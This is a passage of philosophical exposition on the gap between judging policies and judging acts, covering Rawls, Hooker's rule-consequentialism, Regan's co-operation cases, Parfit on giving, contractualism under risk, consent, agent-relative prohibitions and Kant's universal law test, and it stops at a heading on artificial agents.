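In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. If a boy asks why the judge sent a man to prison, the answer is that the man committed a robbery and the court found him guilty. If he asks why there are prisons, the answer is that they protect people from robbery. A utilitarian legislator can support a system of punishment for its future benefits, even if judges in that system look to past crimes and never ask whether a particular sentence would be useful.

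Critics objected that utilitarians would punish an innocent person whenever it deterred enough crime. Rawls replied by describing "telishment", an institution whose officials could secretly frame innocent people when they thought it would benefit society. A utilitarian has to ask who would hold this power, what would stop them from abusing it, and how people would feel about the courts if any convict might have been framed. Rawls thought such an institution was very unlikely to be justified. Someone who considers only a single useful frame-up overlooks most of these problems.

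Rawls also argued that some rules create the acts they govern. A batter cannot get a fourth strike by showing that it would be best on the whole, because baseball has no fourth strike. Rawls thought that a person who makes a promise gives up the freedom to decide later on general utilitarian grounds whether to keep it, and that anyone who claims that freedom misunderstands what promising is.

This explains why "it would be slightly better to break it" sounds like a poor excuse for breaking a promise. But the rules of baseball do not settle whether a batter should walk off the field, and someone who understands promising can still ask whether to keep this promise. Rawls thought that practices define relatively few of the acts in moral life. No practice defines the act of pulling a child out of a river, for example. The transfer claim therefore needs a more general theory to cover such acts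 and to explain why people should stay within the practices they have.

### Hooker's theory

Hooker holds that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the code of rules whose widespread internalization would have the highest expected value. Internalizing a rule means acquiring motives and dispositions that fit it, so he counts all the effects of people accepting a code, not just the effects of their obeying it. For example, a ban on favouring one's own children would distress many parents before they had done anything to comply, and some might be able to comply only by suppressing their affection.

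Hooker also counts the burden of teaching a code, which grows with the number of rules, their complexity, and how much they go against people's inclinations. The best code on this test is fairly close to common morality. It forbids physical attacks, theft, promise-breaking and lying, and requires people to take special responsibility for their children and give some priority to their friends. It also requires them to help others and prevent disasters, but not to make sacrifices that are more than "significant" when added up over a whole life. He admits this limit is vague but thinks a precise one would be too inflexible.

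Most act-consequentialists, including Hare, would recommend rules like these only as a decision procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) calls that position "partial" rule-consequentialism. The "full" version also uses rules to settle which acts are wrong and when people deserve blame. Its proponents normally look for one code for everybody, whereas an act-consequentialist might recommend different procedures to people with different abilities.

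Hooker gives an example to show why rules should be part of the criterion as well as the procedure. An employee left work early yesterday, and her boss asks whether she did. She is almost certain that a lie would go undetected and that the truth would create tension between them. No disaster is likely, so the decision procedure that act-consequentialists recommend leads her to tell the truth. But lying has the higher expected value, so by their criterion she acts wrongly in telling the truth.

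Since act-consequentialists usually judge blame by its results too, they might have to blame the employee for deciding as they had advised. They might even have to blame a person who followed their advice and also did the best act. Hooker grants that this combination of views is consistent, but finds it extremely counterintuitive. He would connect blame with wrongness, so that wrong acts deserve blame unless the person has an excuse. If the best rules also determine what is wrong, someone who follows them needs no excuse.

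An act-consequentialist could accept Hooker's account of blame and say that following the best procedure *is* an excuse. Clare's defence is similar. The excuse is odd because the employee knew what she was doing and nobody had deceived or forced her, but it lets act-consequentialists avoid blaming people for following the procedure they recommend. The example therefore makes rule-consequentialism look simpler, but it does not show that act-consequentialism is false.

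### Two people and two buttons

The case for judging acts by shared rules is stronger when a good result depends on several people. Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, discusses an example from Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The value of the result depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
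|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes. If either had pushed alone, the value would have fallen from 6 to 0. Each has therefore done the best act available to him, given what the other did, and so has acted rightly by the act-consequentialist criterion. But the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed, in which case both would also have acted rightly. Parfit points out that in cases of this kind the theory does not direct people away from the best outcome, but fails to direct them towards it.

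This is why the earlier proof that direct and indirect application must agree assumed only one agent. The best single policy for both men would be to push. A theory that judges acts by the best rule for both can therefore say that each man acts wrongly by not pushing his button.

That rule works badly, however, if only one of them follows it. Suppose Whiff knows that Poof won't push. If Whiff obeys the rule, the result is 0, when he could have secured 6 by not pushing. Regan thought utilitarians were drawn to two ideas: that each person should do what is best in the circumstances, and that a group should do the best it can together. He argued that no theory based only on which acts people perform can satisfy both.

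Under his own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, what each person should do also depends on what people are willing to do. Each person should find out who else is willing to co-operate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group, given how people outside it will behave. Whiff and Poof should both push their buttons if both are willing to co-operate, but if Poof is not, Whiff should not push his.

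In practice, Whiff may not know what Poof will do. If *q* is the probability that Poof pushes, pushing has an expected value of 10*q* and not pushing has one of 6(1 − *q*), so pushing is better whenever *q* is above 37.5 per cent. Whiff could also send a note saying that he will push. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites D. H. Hodgson among those who argued that trust would break down between people who calculated in every case, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who denied it. Singer and Lewis seem right about this example, because Whiff and Poof want the same thing, so neither could gain by misleading the other.

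### The altruist's dilemma

Co-operation is harder when it needs more people and when acting alone is a safe alternative. Hayward's *Doing Our "Best"?* describes Henry, a graduate who wants to make the world better and believes that political reform would do the most good. An organisation called Doing the Best We Can advises him to earn money and give it to effective charities instead, since reform needs many people and he is unlikely to find enough of them. Henry takes the advice, then realises that his fellow graduates, who might have joined him, have received it too.

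Suppose each of ten graduates can do 1 unit of good by giving to charity, for 10 units in total. A campaign for reform would do 100 units of good if all ten joined it, and none otherwise. If Henry treats each of the other nine as equally likely to join or not, the chance that they will all join is 1 in 512. Joining then has an expected value of about 0.2 units, so he gives to charity, and so does everyone else who reasons this way. Joining would be better only if each of the others were at least about 60 per cent likely to join.

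Hayward supposes that the graduates are perfectly rational and take advice only when it states reasons they already have. If the organisation had told them all to campaign, its advice would therefore have moved them only if each already had a reason to do so. On the act-consequentialist account, none of them has such a reason unless enough others will join, and the others are in the same position.

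Hayward concludes that there are two kinds of utilitarian reason. One is a reason to do what is best given what others will probably do. The other, which he calls a "team reason", is a reason to play one's part in the best thing the group can do. He thinks neither takes priority, so Henry has no clear answer. If Henry acts on his team reasons and the others don't act on theirs, he gives up 1 unit of good and achieves nothing.

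His solution is for people to cooperate by default. Trade unionists who value solidarity do not calculate before each strike whether their own participation will matter. Once people can rely on one another to join, each also has an ordinary act-consequentialist reason to join. This is a case for indirect application, with the advantage that nobody needs to hide the reasons for it.

Hayward's graduates know only that the others are rational altruists. Real graduates could talk to one another, and each could sign a pledge that commits them to campaign only if all ten sign. Signing would then be safe, and each could see that it was best. The dilemma is more serious for large movements, where people cannot make such a pledge or check who will honour it.

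### How much one person should give

Rules for a group can also reduce how much a theory requires of each member. Parfit discusses how much rich people should give to the poor, knowing that most rich people will give very little. Even if he gave away nine-tenths of his income, part of the remaining tenth would do more good if very poor people spent it. So act-consequentialism implies that he should give away almost everything.

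Parfit compares this with *Collective Consequentialism*, on which each person should give the amount that would make the outcome best if everyone gave it. More exactly, each should give what they would owe under an ideal international income tax, which would take a larger share from richer people. For people as rich as Parfit, the share might be a half or a quarter of their income, since larger gifts might damage the economies that produce the money or be more than poorer economies could absorb.

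Suppose that 100 people each have an income of $100,000, and that it would take $2.5 million to meet the needs of the poor. If they all give a quarter of their income, they raise the whole sum. If only ten will give, Collective Consequentialism still requires $25,000 from each, which leaves $2.25 million of need unmet. Act-consequentialism requires far more from each of them. If each gave $90,000, they would raise $900,000.

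The two theories agree if everyone complies, because then nobody needs to give more than $25,000. They disagree about what people should do when others don't comply. Parfit sees the appeal of asking less of the few who do give, and he thinks it may be unfair to ask them for almost everything. But he warns that some versions of Collective Consequentialism ignore what will actually happen, "in ways that may be disastrous".

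The philosopher C. D. Broad had raised a similar problem in 1916. According to Baum, Broad called the argument "What if everyone did that?" the principle of false universalization, because it judges an act by the consequences of something we know to be false. The ten givers know that the other ninety will not give, so they need some reason to care how much good it would do if everyone gave a quarter of their income.

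### Collapse into act-consequentialism

David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that some forms of rule-utilitarianism agree with act-utilitarianism about every act, and so are not really an alternative to it. For example, if breaking a promise would do more good in cases of a certain kind, then "keep your promises except in cases of that kind" looks like a better rule than "keep your promises". One can keep adding exceptions until the rule permits people to break a promise whenever doing so would be best, as act-utilitarianism does.

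Hooker's theory avoids this because people have to learn the rules. Suppose the most useful exception to a rule would gain 40 units, the next three would gain 20, 10 and 5, and teaching each one would lose 8. The best code includes the first three and leaves out the fourth, although people would do more good if they already knew it. Exceptions can also reduce trust, as they did when drivers worried about how often the doctor would find an emergency. Act-consequentialism applies to the act itself, so the loss from teaching everyone an exception is no reason to condemn someone who acts on one she worked out herself.

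The button case shows that some forms of rule-consequentialism would not collapse even if teaching were free and perfect. Baum notes that Allan Gibbard used a very similar case in 1965 to examine how the two theories are related. In Gibbard's version, Jones and Smith get cake and ice cream if both hold down their buttons at ten o'clock, electric shocks if only one does, and nothing if neither does.

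In Regan's version, if both men follow the rule "push", the result is certain to be 10. If both follow the rule "do whatever is best, given what the other person does", the result may be 10 or 6, because they also obey this rule if neither pushes. An exception that improves one person's choice while the other's stays fixed can therefore make things worse when both people adopt it.

### Rule worship

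If the two theories do differ, the rule-consequentialist sometimes has to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1956 that this was irrational "rule worship". People adopted the rule because of the good it does, so it seems strange to follow it when they know that breaking it would do more. Parfit objected in much the same way to Gauthier's claim about dispositions. A related objection is that rule-consequentialism is incoherent, because its goal is the best consequences but it forbids acts that would produce them.

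Hooker replies that the charge of incoherence applies only to people who start with an overriding commitment to maximise the good, and he does not start with one. He argues for rule-consequentialism by seeking *reflective equilibrium*, that is, by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. He thinks his theory fits people's considered convictions better than any other theory with an impartial principle at its base. This argument does not rely on the premise that people ought always to bring about the best outcome.

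Hooker also agrees with Susan Wolf that morality can be a practice whose point is the greatest good of the greatest number, even if that isn't the point of anyone's life. Similarly, a referee can believe that football exists for people's enjoyment and still disallow a goal that would delight the crowd. But Hooker accepts that he would first have to show that morality is such a practice, and he would again rely on reflective equilibrium to do so.

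This answers the charge of incoherence, but it won't satisfy someone who accepts Smart's starting point. As Hayward observes, Hooker gives independent weight to common moral convictions, so he does not derive people's reasons solely from the goal of promoting well-being. A strict utilitarian can also explain those convictions away as merely useful attitudes, as Sidgwick's defenders do. The dispute then depends on whether these convictions are evidence about what is right or only the results of a good moral education.

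Utilitarians can also defend rules by appealing to Hayward's team reasons. If someone follows a principle because that is her part in the best thing a group can do, she is still acting for the sake of the good. This defence covers Henry if he joins the campaign, but it does not obviously cover the employee. Her lie would go undetected and would not stop anyone else from telling the truth, and if everyone lied only in such cases, people might be slightly better off. To explain why she should tell the truth, a rule-consequentialist has to argue that it is hard to teach people to recognise such cases, but the employee does not face that difficulty today.

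Hooker describes a further argument for rule-consequentialism that Parfit gave late in life, about acts that each harm many people by an amount too small to notice. Baum retells an example from Jonathan Glover in which 100 bandits steal the lunches of 100 hungry villagers. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each plainly does harm. If each takes a single bean from every bowl, the villagers lose just as much, but no villager notices the effect of any one bandit. Rules that forbid such thefts explain why all the bandits act wrongly. But Chappell's reply about pollution applies here too, because the average theft does some harm. So the example supports rule-consequentialism only if each theft makes no difference at all, rather than a difference too small to notice.

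### Disasters

Rule worship is most troubling when a great deal is at stake. If someone could prevent a death only by breaking a minor promise, a theory that required her to keep the promise would be very hard to believe. Hooker avoids this problem by including a rule that requires people to prevent disasters and overrides the other rules. He defends this rule as he defends the rest of the code, on the grounds that people would be better off if everyone accepted it.

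An overriding rule against disasters is much narrower than an overriding rule to do the most good. If keeping a promise would produce 50 units of good and breaking it would produce 52, Hooker's code requires the person to keep it, but she may break it if keeping it would lead to somebody's death. The narrower rule is also easier to apply honestly, since most people can tell a threat to someone's life from a small gain in overall well-being.

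The disaster clause needs a threshold, though. If a disaster means a loss of at least 100 units, a person must keep a promise when doing so would cause a loss of 99 units, but break it when the loss would be 101. Leaving the threshold vague makes this jump less obvious but does not remove it. The code could instead weigh each rule against the size of the loss, so that it would take a smaller loss to justify breaking a minor promise than a solemn one. This would match people's convictions more closely, but the code would be harder to teach.

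Clare's Imagined Case, in which she saves her child and lets several strangers die, is difficult for the same reason. Hooker's disaster rule can override duties to one's children, and several deaths are certainly a disaster. But the child's death would be one too, and the code does not require more than a significant sacrifice, which losing a child surely exceeds. Rule-consequentialism may therefore permit her choice, but that depends on details of the rules that Hooker leaves open.

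### How many people accept the rules

A rule-consequentialist has to specify how many people would accept a code in order to rank codes by their effects. If everyone accepted a rule against violence, nobody would need rules about self-defence, punishment or the treatment of people with no conscience. But a code without such rules would be useless in the real world. *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, a chapter by Hooker (2026), lists utopianism among the main objections to the theory.

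In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Hooker dealt with this by supposing that about 90 per cent of people in each new generation would accept the code. The choice of figure can affect which rule is best. Suppose that a society is comparing three rules about force. "Never use force" is easy to teach, but it leaves people helpless against anyone who rejects it. "Use force only in defence" costs more to teach and reduces the damage. "Use force only in defence, and take turns on patrol" is expensive, but it prevents most attacks. Their values might be as follows:

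| Rule | 100% accept it | 90% accept it | 80% accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use force | 1,000 | 700 | 400 |
| Use force only in defence | 980 | 880 | 780 |
| Defence and patrols | 860 | 840 | 820 |

Each rule is best at one of the three rates. If acts are right or wrong according to the best rule, then hitting an attacker in self-defence is wrong if the theory assumes universal acceptance, but not if it assumes 90 per cent. Missing a turn on patrol becomes wrong if it assumes 80 per cent. On these figures, the first verdict changes at 99 per cent and the second at 85 per cent. It is hard to see why whether an act is wrong should depend on a philosopher's choice between 84 and 86 per cent.

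Michael Ridge suggested in 2006 that rule-consequentialists should choose the rule with the best average value over all acceptance rates, rather than pick a single rate. Averaged over the three columns, the rule allowing force only in defence scores highest, with 880, compared with 840 for patrols and 700 for never using force. But if the values keep falling at the same pace as acceptance declines, and the average covers every rate from 0 to 100 per cent, patrols score highest, with 760, and force only in defence scores 480. The result then depends on how the rules would work in societies where hardly anyone accepted them. Using the rate that people actually expect would avoid this, but teaching a code affects how many people accept it, so the rate may differ between codes.

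A rule can also include instructions for different levels of compliance. Lyons objected that rule-utilitarianism makes people sacrifice for nothing when others ignore the rules. Hooker's example is a burdensome rule to protect the environment that nobody else is following. Douglas Portmore put a version of this objection to Parfit in 2017, arguing that a person in this position lacks sufficient reason to comply. Parfit replied that the best rules must work well at different rates of acceptance, and that one of them would be not to make sacrifices that do no good.

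That is a sensible exception for a lone conservationist, but it can bring back the problem that shared rules were meant to solve. Suppose that Whiff and Poof both accept the rule "push, unless pushing would do no good". If neither pushes, neither would have done any good by pushing alone, so both have obeyed the rule and still lose 4 units. Regan's theory avoids this by making the exception depend on whether the other person is *willing* to push. If both are willing and know it, neither can use the exception.

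## Fairness, consent and prohibitions applied to policies

Most of the principles discussed so far rank outcomes by how much good they contain. But people also think they should treat others fairly, act only in ways they could justify to each person, and never do certain things, whatever the results. These principles can also support a policy but count against an act that carries it out.

### One kidney, two patients

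Ann and Bob will both die without a new kidney, and a hospital has only one. Their needs and prospects are the same, so the surgeon tosses a coin to give them equal chances, and Ann wins. Before the surgeon operates, Bob asks for another toss. He argues that operating now would leave him with no chance, whereas another toss would give each of them an even chance. If that was better than simply giving Ann the kidney before the first toss, he says, it is better now. The loser of each later toss could say the same, so a surgeon who always accepted the argument would never operate.

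The puzzle grew out of a dispute between two economists. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that, on certain assumptions about rational choice, the value of an outcome for society is a weighted sum of its value for each person. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, giving the kidney to either Ann or Bob has a total value of 1. Tossing a coin also has an expected value of 1, so on this view it is no better than picking Ann.

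Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. He rejected Harsanyi's use of the *sure-thing principle*, on which a comparison of two options should ignore any circumstances in which they have the same result. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney, just as she would have without the toss. If it lands tails, Bob gets it instead, which is just as good. By this principle, tossing cannot be an improvement. Someone who agrees with Diamond ranks the toss above both of its possible results, which is why a second toss looks attractive. On Harsanyi's view, the surgeon has no reason to toss the coin a first or a second time.

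In 1989, Mark Machina replied to arguments like Bob's with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her children gets a treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she can tell him that he has had his chance. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, takes a similar idea from the philosopher John Broome, that anyone who loses has some ground for complaint, but a stronger one if they never could have won. On this view, operating on Ann after a toss is fairer than operating on her without one, and direct application of the principle recommends going ahead.

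A second toss would not make the whole procedure fairer either. Bob's chance is 50 per cent whether the surgeon tosses once or tosses twice and counts only the last result. If she tosses again only when Bob loses, his chance rises to 75 per cent, which is unfair to Ann.

This reply requires the surgeon to judge her act partly by what has already happened. Looking to the past was hard to defend for the self-interested farmer, because having once given his word does not make his future any better. It is more natural when judging fairness, which often depends on how people came to have what they have. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, mention the United States' Diversity Visa Lottery, which gives an equal chance to every applicant who meets minimum conditions. We could not tell whether that lottery was fair just by looking at a list of the winners.

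Not everyone thinks that an earlier chance settles what is fair. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018) found in a laboratory experiment that people most often chose equal opportunities beforehand and switched to equal outcomes afterwards. For example, someone might prefer that two people draw lots for $20 rather than get $9 each, but change her mind once she knows who would win. If she regarded the switch as a lapse, she might want to commit herself in advance, so the researchers examined whether people wanted commitment and what they planned to do in each eventuality. Their slides, *When Fairness Isn't Fair*, report strong support for the explanation that people's preferences were consistent over time but did not depend on outcomes alone. This suggests that many people who switch are not departing from their own plans, though it doesn't show that switching is right.

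### Complaints before and after the event

In T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is right if it can be justified to each person, meaning that it is permitted by a principle nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so a large number of small complaints cannot together outweigh one serious complaint. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering agonising electric shocks, and stopping them would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Each viewer's complaint is trivial compared with the worker's, so someone should stop the shocks however many people are watching.

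When an act only risks harm, contractualists have to decide how to measure complaints. *Ex ante* contractualists measure them by each person's prospects before the act, while *ex post* contractualists measure them by the harm that people will end up suffering, even if nobody knows yet who those people are.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, used vaccines to compare the two approaches. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out three options:

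| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one leg paralysed | 0 |
| 2 | Each has a separate 0.1 per cent chance of dying; the rest are unharmed | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 known children die; the rest are unharmed | 1,000 |

Ex ante contractualists prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, because a 0.1 per cent risk of death gives a child a weaker complaint than the certainty of a paralysed leg. They prefer Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, under which 1,000 children face certain death. Ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1 over both others. With Vaccine 2 it is practically certain that some child will die, and that child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg.

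Frick's main argument for Vaccine 2 begins with a single child. Suppose that full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. The expected value for her is then 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2, so a guardian who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so it seems odd that choosing it for all of them would be wrong.

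Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that supports the ex post approach. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field with a hidden mine, which is certain to injure one of them. Only you can remove it, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. The ex ante approach discounts each labourer's complaint by the 1 per cent chance of injury, which reduces it from 10 to 0.1. Your complaint is 1, so you may leave the mine there. Most people would think you should remove it, since you know that somebody will be injured otherwise.

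### A policy that everyone favours and a step that someone can reject

Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante approach because it appears to permit forced medical experiments. Imagine that a country of a million people will choose 100 at random for experiments that kill them, and the results will save 10,000 of the others. Each person faces a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying in the experiments and gains about a 1 in 100 chance that the results will save her life, so nobody has a complaint against the policy beforehand. Then the lottery picks Carl. If each experiment contributes equally to the results, sparing him would increase everyone else's risk by only about 1 in 10,000, so his complaint against certain death is by far the strongest. Ex ante contractualists must now condemn taking him to the laboratory, even though they approved the policy knowing they would condemn taking anyone the lottery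 picked.

According to Suikkanen, Frick replies with a *decomposition test*. When an activity has several stages, people must be able to justify each voluntary act to everyone at the time they do it. The experiments fail the test because the act of taking a subject into the laboratory can't be justified to that subject at that time. Vaccine 2 passes because each child faces only a 0.1 per cent risk when injected.

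The test removes the conflict by giving priority to the later judgement, but it can forbid a plan that would improve everyone's prospects. Steuwer discusses a story that Anatol Rapoport told but could not vouch for, about an air base where pilots had a 1 in 4 chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the planes would have flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return. If pilots had drawn lots, each would have had a 1 in 2 chance of surviving. Steuwer thinks it was right to reject the plan because the commanders would have sent the chosen pilots to certain death. But a pilot could complain beforehand that rejecting it halved his chance of survival.

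The same conflict arises when nobody has to seize or kill anyone. In another of Frick's cases, an accident has trapped a miner, Jones, and the money for rescuing him could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Jones has the strongest complaint, so ex ante contractualists would rescue him, although two more of the other miners could then be expected to die. If the mine had chosen its policy earlier, when each of the 101 miners was equally likely to become the trapped one, a policy of rescue would have given each a risk of death of 100/101 × 3 per cent, or about 2.97 per cent. Spending the money on prevention would have given each a risk of about 1.98 per cent, including the chance of being left to die. Every miner would therefore have had reason to favour a policy that ex ante contractualists would condemn once they knew who was trapped.

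Frick accepts that concern for people's general well-being can outweigh Jones's complaint when enough lives are at stake. Rüger objects that ex post contractualists could equally add such a principle to their own theory when that theory has unattractive implications. The principle would also leave the conflict in place whenever too few lives were at stake to outweigh the complaint.

### Learning a name

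Rüger argues that the ex ante approach depends too much on who happens to know what. Suppose that two vaccines will each fail for a different group of 1,000 children because of their genes, and that the hospital has lost the records identifying them. It has no reason to prefer either vaccine, so it picks one, then recovers the records for that vaccine alone. The children it now knows to be doomed have very strong complaints, while everyone still has only a small risk under the other vaccine, so ex ante contractualists would have to switch. Rüger thinks this would be an unnecessary "second lottery", much like Bob's second toss.

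Ignorance can also change what contractualists require when only one person will die. In Rüger's main example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the box made of ordinary glass, the hostage inside will die. If he shoots at the other 25, their thicker glass will save the hostages but leave them with permanent scars, reducing the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. When you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists tell you to save her. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, shooting at the ordinary box gives each hostage an expected value of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, compared with about 9.52 for shooting at the others. Ex ante contractualists must then let the villain kill one person to spare the other 25 from scarring.

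Steuwer avoids this by distinguishing real chances from ignorance. Whoever is in the ordinary box is certain to die if the villain shoots at it, and has a full complaint even if nobody knows her name. For the same reason, the children whose genes will make a vaccine fail have full complaints before anyone finds the records, so finding the records is no reason to switch. People whose fate still depends on a truly random event have weaker complaints. Rüger doubts that such events exist, in which case Steuwer would have to treat every victim as doomed from the start.

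Ex post contractualists' judgement can depend on how many people one decision covers, even though they do not need to know the victims' names. In another of Steuwer's examples, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each of them a separate 1 in 40 million chance of dying. The chance that somebody dies is about 63 per cent in a state of 40 million people, but just over 1 per cent in Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents. If ex post contractualists discount the worst possible complaint by the probability that nobody will have it, they would allow a county of this size, but not the state, to release the chemical. Yet if every local authority released it, each resident would face the same risk as under the statewide decision.

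Suikkanen tries to combine the two approaches by letting people object both to the harm they suffered and to the risks they lived under. With the earlier values, paralysis is a loss of 2 and death a loss of 10. Suppose the complaint about a risk is *w* times the expected loss. A child given Vaccine 1 then has a total complaint of 2 + 2*w*, and a child killed by the failure of Vaccine 2 has a total complaint of 10 + 0.01*w*. Vaccine 2 is acceptable only if *w* is above about 4. It is hard to see why living under a risk should be four times as bad as the expected loss.

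### Consent that cannot be withdrawn

Actual consent might justify some of these policies. If the pilots had all agreed to draw lots, the losers would have had less reason to complain, though some might have changed their minds before takeoff. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) considers the principle that it is wrong to treat people in any way to which they could not rationally have given unconditional consent in advance. Consent is unconditional if they cannot withdraw it later.

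Before anaesthetics, patients could rationally consent in advance to being held down during surgery, because they knew pain would distort their judgement. Parfit also imagines rescuers who can save either your leg or a stranger's life. If stopping halfway would be dangerous, you could rationally tell them to save the stranger even if you later change your mind, because withdrawing your consent would not make losing the leg much worse. But people could seldom rationally give advance consent to sex that would hold even if they later changed their minds, since whether they consent at the time greatly affects what is done to them.

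The pilots are a harder case. Death is the main harm whether or not they still agree, but forcing a terrified man into a plane is a further wrong, and the lottery does not obviously excuse it. Parfit also asks what people could rationally choose if they knew all the relevant facts, so a pilot's ignorance about who will lose cannot by itself make his consent rational. He needs a good enough reason to accept the plan even knowing that he will lose. Parfit thinks people can have such reasons, because they may rationally give other people's well-being as much weight as their own.

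### Building something that kills once

Suppose an engineer believes she must never kill an innocent person. She can build an armed guard that will kill one innocent person and thereby stop a gang from murdering five others. Whether she may build it depends partly on the goal her prohibition gives her.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit calls a theory *agent-neutral* if it gives everyone the same aims and *agent-relative* if it gives different people different aims. "That there be as few killings as possible" is an agent-neutral aim. It supports building the guard, and would also support the engineer herself killing the one person. "That I do not kill" is agent-relative, because it gives each person an aim about her own acts. It forbids her to kill one person even to prevent five murders.

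The implications of the agent-relative aim depend on whether the guard's acts count as the engineer's. Someone who sets a spring gun and is asleep when it shoots a visitor has still shot the visitor. If the guard is like a spring gun and it kills someone, the engineer has killed that person by building it and switching it on, which the prohibition forbids. In that case direct and indirect application agree, because choosing how the guard will act is a way of doing what it does.

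If the guard's acts are not the engineer's own, the killing is only a foreseen effect of building the guard. Similarly, a self-defence teacher may foresee that one of her thousands of students will someday kill an innocent person, but she will not have killed that person. The prohibition then allows the engineer to build the guard, and the lives it would save are a strong reason to do so. Yet the guard will do something that she could not permissibly do in its place. So the prohibition gives different results when applied to the act and when applied to the choice of the guard's decision procedure, even though the engineer never breaks it.

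This permission is narrower than it looks, because most people who accept a prohibition on killing also think it is wrong to aim at an innocent person's death through somebody else. For example, hardly anyone would say that a man may hire an assassin to prevent five murders, even though he does not pull the trigger himself.

| The engineer's principle | The guard's killing is her act | The killing is a foreseen effect of her act |
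|---|---|---|
| Make killings as few as possible | Build it | Build it |
| Never kill | Do not build it | May build it |
| Never kill or aim at a death | Do not build it | May build it only if the death is a side effect |

In the original example, the death is how the guard stops the gang, so on either reading the third principle forbids building the guard. How far the guard's acts count as the builder's own probably depends on how closely she determined its behaviour and whether it can recognise reasons against killing and refuse. There may be no sharp line between setting a trap and training someone who then decides for himself.

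Even an agent-relative aim can allow someone to kill one person to avoid killing several. Suppose the engineer has already sold guards with a fault that will kill five people, and that an update would make them kill one different person instead. If the guards' acts count as hers, she will have killed five people unless she acts. She should install the update if her aim is "that I kill as few people as possible". The aim "that I do not kill now" rules the update out, because it concerns only what she does at this moment. Her case for the update is much stronger than her case for building a guard to stop a gang, since she is responsible for the threat to the five.

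Real products rarely make any particular death certain. Suppose a company sells a million lifts, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone. It can expect 10 deaths, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. If the prohibition covers any risk of killing, the company may not sell even one lift. If it covers only acts with more than a 1 per cent chance of killing, the company may make each sale but may not adopt the policy of making them all. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this kind of problem for absolute prohibitions in 2006. Card and Smith describe prohibitions as constraints on either the available acts or the available policies, and with lifts the two have opposite implications. A supporter of prohibitions could apply them only to acts that aim at death, and judge risky products by whether the maker took reasonable precautions. Most people think about lifts this way,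 but a supporter who does so gives up the idea that the prohibition itself can determine how much risk is too much.

### Kant's universal law test

Immanuel Kant's test for acts already applies to something like a policy. A *maxim* is the principle on which a person acts, such as "when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, though I know I won't". Kant held that people should act only on maxims that they could will to be universal laws. If everyone who needed money made false promises, nobody would believe them, so the borrower's plan works only because other people don't do the same.

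Unlike act utilitarianism, Kant's test does not separately rank acts by their results. A person who acts on a maxim that fails the test acts wrongly, however much good she does.

But the result depends on how one describes the maxim. "I will make a false promise to a man named Otto on the first Tuesday in March" could be a universal law without making anyone distrust promises. Kantians answer that this is not the borrower's real maxim, since he would have made the same promise on another day. That answer deals with irrelevant details, but some details matter. In one of Parfit's cases, you ask Parfit whether Grey committed a murder. If you learned that Grey did, you could not hide your knowledge, and Grey would kill you too. Only a lie will save your life. Parfit argues that you would consent to the lie if you could, and that it is as innocent as the lies people tell to arrange a surprise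 party. A maxim of lying only in such cases seems fit to be a universal law, although Kant notoriously denied that one may lie to a murderer to save a friend. As a maxim includes more such conditions, testing it becomes more like judging the particular case.

The test can also allow more than one policy without ranking them. For Whiff and Poof, both "push" and "do not push" could be universal laws without defeating anyone's purpose, although they do more good if both push. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit revised Kant's test so that everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. He argued that these are the principles that would make things go best, which favours pushing. But his version has the same problem as rule consequentialism when Whiff knows that Poof will not push and must decide what to do.

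People can also misjudge their own maxims, which creates a practical gap. Kant doubted that anyone could be certain of her real motives. Suppose that a woman considers lying on 100 occasions and each time believes that her maxim passes the test, but is right only 60 times. A rule of never lying would prevent 40 wrong acts. A utilitarian would weigh against this the good that the other 60 lies might have done. If those lies were merely permissible, however, a Kantian need not consider it wrong to give them up, so a principle that only forbids acts can support a strict rule with little loss by its own standard. But Kant also thought people had a duty to help others, and if one of those 60 lies would have saved somebody from Grey, her rule would prevent her from fulfilling that duty.

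## Choosing goals and rules for artificial agents

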